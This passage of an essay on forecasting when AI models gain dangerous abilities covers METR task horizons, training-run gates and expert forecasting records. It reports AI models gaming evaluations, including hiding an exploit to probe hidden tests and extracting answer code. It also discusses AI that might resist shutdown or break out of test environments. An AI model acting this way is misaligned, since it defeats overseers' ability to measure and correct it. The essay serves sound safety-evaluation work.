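Nobody could tell the models apart after two units. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the same difficulty in real runs, most of which ended too early to show the ceiling, so it fits a simpler curve to the early part of each run. Pretraining loss strongly predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with lower loss predicting higher scores. It was a poorer guide to scores before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for Pachocki's view that loss measures what later training can draw out, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning a particular skill will need.

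*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far such forecasts carry over to skills outside the training tasks. It compared an S-shaped curve with one that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in computation. The two were often nearly indistinguishable on the data used for fitting. With further training, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off below that curve.

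Mathematics scores generally followed the forecasts, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. Scores on single benchmarks were also less stable than the average across benchmarks. A dangerous skill, such as planning an attack, is likely to be one the company didn't deliberately train, so its forecast would probably be less reliable too.

### What a gate in the middle of a run could use

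Before training, a developer could record its forecast of the loss, as Marin does, and give it to a regulator or outside auditor. If the actual loss fell well below the forecast, the developer would pause training to find out why and test the model. This would catch a run that was going unexpectedly well, but a run that matched its forecast could still produce a dangerous model.

The developer could also schedule its tests by loss. While a checkpoint's loss is higher than that of a fully tested earlier model with similar training data, the earlier model is a reasonable guide to the checkpoint's capabilities. The most important tests come after the loss falls below the lowest value the developer has seen before.

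Suppose the company's best earlier model finished with a loss of 0.74, and the company expects the new one to finish at 0.72 after 90 days. If the loss follows the earlier curve with a floor of 0.5, it will reach 0.74 at about day 50. A gate at that point leaves about 40 days before the run ends, or fewer if much of the drop comes late. That may be enough time to adapt misuse filters but not to secure the weights.

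Testing the checkpoint without further training would miss most of what post-training adds. The company could briefly train a copy with reinforcement learning on harmless tasks that need similar skills, fit a curve to the results, and assume the highest ceiling consistent with them. In the example above, it would plan for 86 per cent and accept that the model may reach only 56. If the skill is hacking, even harmless tasks might produce a copy that can break out of a test environment, so the company would need sealed systems and close monitoring in place before it reached the gate.

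## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models can complete

A gate in the middle of a training run gives a company a few weeks of notice, but protecting model weights can take a year or more. Earlier warning requires a measure that stays useful over several generations of models, and METR's task horizon is the best-known candidate. The horizon has grown at a fairly regular rate since GPT-2 in 2019, and METR has used the trend to argue that a company's next six months of development would be safe.

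### From human working time to a trend

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 per cent horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They measured it with self-contained, automatically marked tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks came from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and a set of exercises that take people seconds.

To find out how long each task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR relies on experts' estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating its success to the logarithm of the human time. One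 way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets the steepness. If h is four hours and k is 0.8, the agent has a 75 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 25 per cent chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only about 42 minutes.

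METR reported in a 2025 post that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, so task length is a sensible stand-in for difficulty. This fits the trouble that agents have with long sequences of steps.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code, about two hours. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

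Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If it is h<sub>0</sub> today and doubles every d days, then after T days it will be

h<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>T/d</sup>.

METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

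### What the choice of trend does to a date

In January, METR (2026) released a larger test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times for three periods. The last column of this table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to a work-month of 167 hours, which is log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 12), or 3.8 doublings.

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 12 to 167 hours |
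|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months |

If a company had set a capability threshold at one work-month, its models would cross it in January 2027, June 2027 or early 2028, depending on which of the three trends held. The data can't settle which trend to use because they don't show whether the faster pace since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of developers' spending on computation, and a large budget is much harder to increase tenfold than a small one.

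The choice of trend also determines when a company must start preparing. Suppose it needs a year to secure its weights before a model reaches a time horizon of one work-month. On the slowest trend, it can wait until its models have a horizon of about 46 hours. On the fastest, it has to begin at about 10 hours, a horizon Opus 4.6 had already passed.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, so even if the trend were known exactly, the forecast date would be uncertain by about 8 months on the fastest trend and about 17 months on the slowest.

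Changing the tests can change the measured trend even if the models stay the same. When METR updated its task suite, it removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models did worse on the new suite and recent ones did better, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty and thought the new suite was better overall.

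In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the reduction in recent models' horizons at up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast date by about one month on the fastest trend and two on the slowest. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it adds up with every doubling the forecast covers.

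### A trend as a safety argument

METR used the trend in this way in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It also asked how capable OpenAI's models could become in the following six months, including models the company might use internally before release.

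METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It began each projection 60 days in the past, since OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model privately for that long. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its conservative upper bound.

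METR considered whether AI within this bound could pose two dangers: AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that could acquire money and computers, run itself on those computers and resist attempts to shut it down. METR had not measured the horizon at which either would become possible, but it argued that 20 hours was too low for both.

At that level, an agent would still fail more than half the time on projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80 per cent horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. METR had also found that agents did worse in messy environments than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

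METR also had reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up because it thought that, in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write the code themselves. A researcher who still has to review and correct the code can't become ten times as fast, even if the AI writes it instantly.

METR acknowledged that its projection would not hold if OpenAI made an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation. It also disclosed that the projection relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, such as that the company knew of no technique that would make the model drastically better. The projection did not cover misuse, biological weapons or sabotage inside the company. METR also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

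Outside evaluators usually lack a developer's advance knowledge of breakthroughs and large increases in computation. A company could therefore make this kind of argument more reliable by disclosing its training plans, and METR said it hoped to work with developers on this.

### Whether the projection held

The results up to April 2026 were close to the projected worst case. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 doubled the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two months after that model's release in December 2025. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, just under the projected worst case, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2. Mythos Preview, which AISI was already testing in April, exceeded the worst case with a horizon of 16 hours or more.

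This doesn't show that the projection failed. METR fitted it to OpenAI's models, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from Anthropic. METR also made the projection on the old suite and measured these models on the new one. Changing the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. If the projected worst case rose by similar amounts, it would lie between about 15 and 21 hours, and the estimate for Mythos Preview begins within that range.

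Still, a worst case that only 2.5 per cent of projections exceeded should have left a wider margin. The most likely explanation is that the industry progressed faster than earlier OpenAI models had suggested. A gate based on one company's record could fail in the same way, particularly if the company later adopts a competitor's new method.

METR's judgement about danger has so far held up better than its number. A year later, leading models had passed task lengths of 20 hours, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold, not tenfold. However, this estimate measured the pace of progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but this happened after the six months had ended and was not one of the two dangers METR had assessed.

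### The ceiling of the tests

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated the longest horizon its task suite could measure by combining the best result that any agent had achieved on each task into one hypothetical agent. That agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes when some possibly faulty tasks were excluded.

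The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated". The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quoted David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

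The suite's measurements therefore became imprecise just below 20 hours, which METR had treated as a safe upper bound. The interval for Mythos Preview included 20 hours, so the measurement did not establish whether the model was above or below that bound. A developer using such a bound as a capability threshold would have had to assume that the model might have crossed it.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thought the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because the suite lacked hard enough tasks only at a 50 per cent success rate and could still measure progress at 80 or 95 per cent. This is a fair point about the suite, and the two measures can differ greatly. When Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly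 five hours*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50 per cent horizon but reached 30 minutes at 80 per cent, so a developer that watched only the 80 per cent figure would have seen no progress.

METR responds that time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete at a given success rate, have grown at similar rates for 50 and 80 per cent success. It adds that estimating a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and that the result would depend heavily on a few broken ones. But a rule for holding back training or release must also use the success rate that matches the danger. An attacker who can try a break-in repeatedly may need an agent to succeed only one time in ten. A company that wants to leave its research to agents with little supervision needs them to succeed far more than 80 per cent of the time.

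### Agents that cheat

Models increasingly exploit faults in the tests. METR found 14 such cases among 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and counted them as failures. It also identified seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. The estimate changes considerably depending on how these cases and tasks are treated.

| How METR counts the runs | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating as failure (main result) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
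| Cheating as failure, without the seven tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cheating as success, without the seven tasks | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The highest value is nearly twice the lowest. METR's conclusion about risk was the same either way, because even the highest was well below 20 hours.

By June 2026 the problem was much worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts, so one model could have very different horizons under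 equally defensible rules.

Counting these runs as failures is right for measuring software engineering, since the model did not do the work. For a gate on hacking, it could hide the most important evidence, because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some of the skill the gate is meant to catch. A company would do better to report cheating separately than to count it only as failures that lower the measured time horizon.

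### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR has since replaced its exhausted measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on work related to AI research, using a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

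This allows a rough check of the three January trends. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they imply about 25, 37 and 63 hours seven months later, when OpenAI released Astra. A working week, about 40 hours, is closest to the 37 hours implied by the trend since 2023. The check is weak because the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to fit any of the three trends and METR had changed the tasks again. But the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by November. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, about a tenfold increase a year, models would go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a work-month in a little over seven months, by about April 2027.

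Models did much worse when the task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear.

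METR had already begun to rely on more than the time horizon. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a test of conceptual reasoning and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

How much the gap between checkable work and judgement matters depends on which capability would hold back training or release. A forecast that AI will soon run a research programme by itself assumes that its judgement will improve too, and a trend in checkable tasks is poor evidence for that. Breaking into a network is closer to the work on which models improve fastest, because the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

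### Critics of the human baseline

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that the original measurements support any forecast. He calculated that METR had used 286 successful human attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly from its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which he thought rewarded slowness. About a third of all HCAST tasks had public solutions that models might have memorised. In the original paper, no model completed more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, which METR regarded as closer to real work.

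METR did pay bonuses for speed, including one for whoever finished a task fastest, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. On a task that took two hours on average at $100 an hour, the bonus was $200, while taking an extra half hour earned $50. The bonus gave people a reason to hurry only if they had a good chance of being fastest. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for experts who know the work. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, one of the paper's authors has argued that its central findings hold despite the criticism.

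For a forecast, the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. If METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all double the true times, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A company that set its threshold in METR's own units would not be affected. But if only the times for long tasks were too long, recent models would look more capable than they are and the trend would look too steep. That possibility is harder to dismiss, because METR estimated the times for most of its longest tasks without timing anyone. Memorised solutions could also distort the trend if newer models had seen more of them.

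Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 100 to 200, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that ability itself is growing at a steady rate. This undermines claims about how fast AI is improving in general. A gate can work without equal steps if someone knows which horizon is dangerous, but METR could only argue that 20 hours was too low.

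### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence against relying on METR-style horizons comes from AI companies' own data. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these horizons with how agents perform on the daily work of AI researchers. At an 80 per cent success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

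Part of the gap comes from METR's definition of task length, which uses the time a capable newcomer would need. A specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could explain. METR's 2025 safety argument also assumed that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam's figures support that assumption and suggest a gate based on the trend would more often trigger too early than too late.

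Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, the trend in METR's tasks would be a poor guide to dates as well as levels. As a partial check, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent.

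Logistic curves like METR's, drawn through those figures at the middle of each range, put the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It therefore doubles about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, since each curve rests on two points and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the range of the data. But they suggest that both sides could be right, with agents succeeding at much longer tasks than before while still failing at many short ones.

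The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those writing code for the systems that run its models. A threshold for automating AI research would have to specify which kinds of work count, because a company could cross it for one kind long before another.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for large gaps, and that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months each. A forecaster who accepted his figures could therefore keep METR's trend and expect the danger two years later, but only if performance on real work grows as fast as performance on the tests. OpenAI's figures so far suggest that, at the 80 per cent level, performance on real work grows more slowly.

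## How well experts and forecasters have predicted dangerous abilities

Trends in benchmark scores or task length don't show how dangerous a model will be, so someone has to judge which abilities matter, when models will have them and how much harm they could do. Companies and regulators can ask specialists, such as virologists, or superforecasters. Several panels have made such predictions since 2022, and some can now be checked against results. The panels mostly expected models to take longer to pass tests than they did. But when they predicted the results of a laboratory trial, they expected AI to help beginners far more than it did.

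### Scoring a forecast

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings by the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) gives the median forecasts as 60 per cent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the same rise in autonomous action, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

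The gaps between these probabilities and the outcomes are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.70, which gives a Brier score (the average squared gap) of 0.26. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. But three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, the same answers would have scored 0.12.

Good forecasters are also calibrated: events they give a 30 per cent chance, for example, happen about 30 per cent of the time. But calibration is not enough for a gate. Suppose that in the earlier example, where 5 of 100 training runs would cross a threshold, one forecaster gives every run a 5 per cent chance. Another gives a 50 per cent chance to ten runs, including the five that cross, and no chance to the other 90. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first can't tell a developer which runs are dangerous.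 Their Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.025. If missing a crossing is 100 times as bad as gating a run, a developer should gate all 100 runs under the first forecast but only ten under the second.

Most panels publish a median number or date without the range around it, so outsiders can see how far off a forecast was but can't fully check the panel's calibration. The table lists the main cases.

| Question | Panel and date | Forecast | Result |
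|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Tournament of experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| When will a model match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test? | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, before April 2025 | After 2030, according to most | By April 2025 |
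| Best score on Cybench (hacking) at the end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents, winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) at the end of 2025 | Same survey | 88% | 81% |
| Will OpenAI raise its weapons rating to high by the end of 2025? | Same survey | 30% chance | Yes |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Expert panel, November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
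| Longest 80 per cent task horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Will the 50 per cent task horizon pass 16 hours by the end of 2026? | 12 METR staff, around the end of 2025 | 68% chance | 16 hours or more by May 2026 |
| Share of novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 60 superforecasters and biosecurity experts, 17 virologists, 2025 | 27% | 5% |

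### Tests that models passed early

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. The institute found that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. These four errors are probably closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same general progress raised all the scores.

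The participants had been too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors did not come only from being slow to expect change. Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters did better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the institute found no evidence that it beat that rule.

The error about virology is more worrying. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Most participants thought that no model would match the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A company that had scheduled its biological safeguards by the panel's dates would have introduced them about five years late.

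The median expert on the same panel had put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. The panel had therefore failed to foresee an ability that, by its own estimates, would make such an epidemic five times as likely.

Panels also rely on what companies have published, which can be out of date before the survey ends. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, close to the roughly 3.7 hours that the slowest of METR's three trends would give. But Anthropic had already built Claude Mythos Preview, and on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put that model's 80 per cent horizon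 at 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from that figure, even the slowest trend would give about seven hours by the end of the year.

Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro also appear to be off by five years, but luck could explain much of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent, the level that the median expert expected by the end of 2030. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast of 14 per cent for 2026 amounts to about two. Five successes in 15 are consistent with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 per cent.

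People who work closely with the measurements seem to have done better. When METR staff answered their informal poll, the best published horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and at least one outside commentator thought their answers were far above the trend. They also gave an average chance of 29 per cent that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast may never be settled cleanly because METR has changed its tasks, though GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week on the new tasks would exceed 32 hours. The staff had also foreseen this difficulty, and put the chance of a usable result at only about 60 per cent.

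Even good forecasters have had to revise their forecasts quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the time horizon would reach 24 hours in 2026. A few months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that it would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The result in that survey most relevant to a gate on hacking is the one on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents relied on a general sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. A company forecasting its own model would not have to guess what it will publish, so its staff might avoid the second mistake.

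But extending the trend might not have been enough. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts for January 2026 were also too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The clearest case of overestimation is the laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute collected predictions before the results were known. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial and gave participants eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

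The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent, or about five people, in the internet group and 5.2 per cent, or about four, in the AI group. Chance matters a lot in such small groups, but the true rate with AI was probably below 13 per cent, less than half the forecast.

Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 per cent. One possible reason is that people who know the work well forget how hard it is for beginners. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that a company should ask superforecasters instead of virologists.

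The two biological results show how much forecasting errors depend on the wording of the question. The panels' forecast for a written test was at least five years too late, and their forecast of what beginners would achieve with AI was about five times too high. A company using both forecasts would have missed a dangerous ability in the first case and raised a false alarm in the second.

Forecasters can also put too much weight on one result. After seeing the trial's outcome, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models was 7 per cent, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent. In a trial group of about 77, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a result outside that range. The forecasters had seen the same figures and one another's predictions, which can bring forecasts closer together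 without improving their accuracy. They expected only 11 per cent by 2030, which would be a surprisingly slow rise if AI's help in the laboratory improved at anything like the pace of its scores on written tests.

### Why a median date is a poor trigger

A company that plans to have its safeguards ready by the median forecast date for a dangerous ability accepts an even chance that the ability will arrive sooner, and the median doesn't show how much sooner. For example, if the median is five years away and the safeguards take a year to build, a company that waits four years to start has an even chance of finishing too late.

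Two forecasters can agree that the median arrival date for an ability is five years away and still disagree about the first year. If one thinks the ability is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, she should put the chance in the first year at 13 per cent. If the other expects slow, steady progress, with a standard deviation of 18 months around the same date, she should put it at about 0.4 per cent. If the loss from a gate is a hundredth of the average loss from a miss, the company should act now on the first forecast and wait on the second.

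A panel's median also hides disagreement. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, but the group's median would have been the same if that quarter had all predicted 100. When deciding on a gate, a minority like this can matter more than the typical view. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a crossing at 1 per cent and a fourth puts it at 30 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the average is about 8, so a gate that costs 5 per cent of the average loss from a missed crossing is worthwhile only if the average is used. Using the average lets one extreme forecast trigger a gate, but that is often the better mistake when misses do far more harm than false alarms.

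A company could avoid some of this by asking instead how likely any of its models is to cross the threshold before new safeguards could be ready. If safeguards take 12 months to build, it needs the probability for the next 12 months. It can weigh that probability directly against the downsides of acting, and a forecaster who answers every few months soon builds up a record that others can score.

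### Which questions get an answer

The record so far is biased because only some forecasts can be checked yet. If a panel predicted in 2025 that an ability would arrive after 2030, and it arrived in 2025, the error is already visible by 2026. If the ability won't arrive until 2045, that error can't be counted yet. Some of the largest known errors, including the one about virologists, are predictions that were too late. They show that panels can be wrong by years in this direction, but not how often.

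Questions about a fixed date are fairer, because they get an answer whatever happens. On the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey scored in per cent, the median forecasts were about 7 points too low on average, ranging from 7 points too high to 20 too low. On the fifth, RE-Bench, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

This panel probably did better than a typical one would have. Half its members expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were more inclined than most experts to expect fast progress. Some also answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. AI Digest noted that o3's score of 24 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

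Benchmark questions are also much easier to settle than questions about harm. The three risk ratings depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models' abilities. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never settled because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Forecasters also did worse on wider effects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached about $30 billion. They overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of roughly three.

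METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey about the harder question of how much AI progress would speed up if AI could automate AI research. Experts disagree about what existing test results imply for this question, so forecasting the scores would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

In the 2022 tournament, a good record of forecasting benchmarks did not show whose views on disaster to trust. Participants who had been more accurate on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-term risks than the others.

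### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make forecasts quick and cheap enough to repeat whenever a new model appears. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, while one start-up's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Such a system could have updated the panel's forecast from the April 2026 survey on the day METR published its result for Mythos Preview.

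AI forecasting systems have improved a great deal since the models in Abaluck's data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark in July 2026. One, from the start-up Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unprecedented events.

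But this comparison has the same weakness as Abaluck's, because the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises this objection in *Not So Fast*, and the institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment also objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Both objections are fair, though the company has an interest in the outcome.

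The forecasting website Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, for the first time. That contest lasts four months, so it doesn't test forecasts several years ahead, which the slowest safeguards require.

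AI forecasters that match superforecasters may also not be good enough for this purpose. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance, and most of those in the biological study did not expect the virology result until after 2030. Developers of AI forecasters can practise on past events by giving a system only the information available at the time and comparing its answer with what happened. But there are few past cases for dangerous abilities, and most of them are the benchmark results in the table.

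A gate also needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a model will cross a threshold if the company trains it with ten times as much computation. Abaluck's proposed evaluators would answer such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that in a test about a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

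## How large a safety margin would make up for forecast error

Expert forecasts and trend extrapolations have both been wrong about when dangerous abilities would arrive, sometimes by years. A company can still act on such forecasts if it sets its warning level far enough below the capability threshold to allow for errors of that size. The size of this margin depends on how long safeguards take to put in place, how fast models improve and how much the tests miss.

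### Counting the margin in doublings

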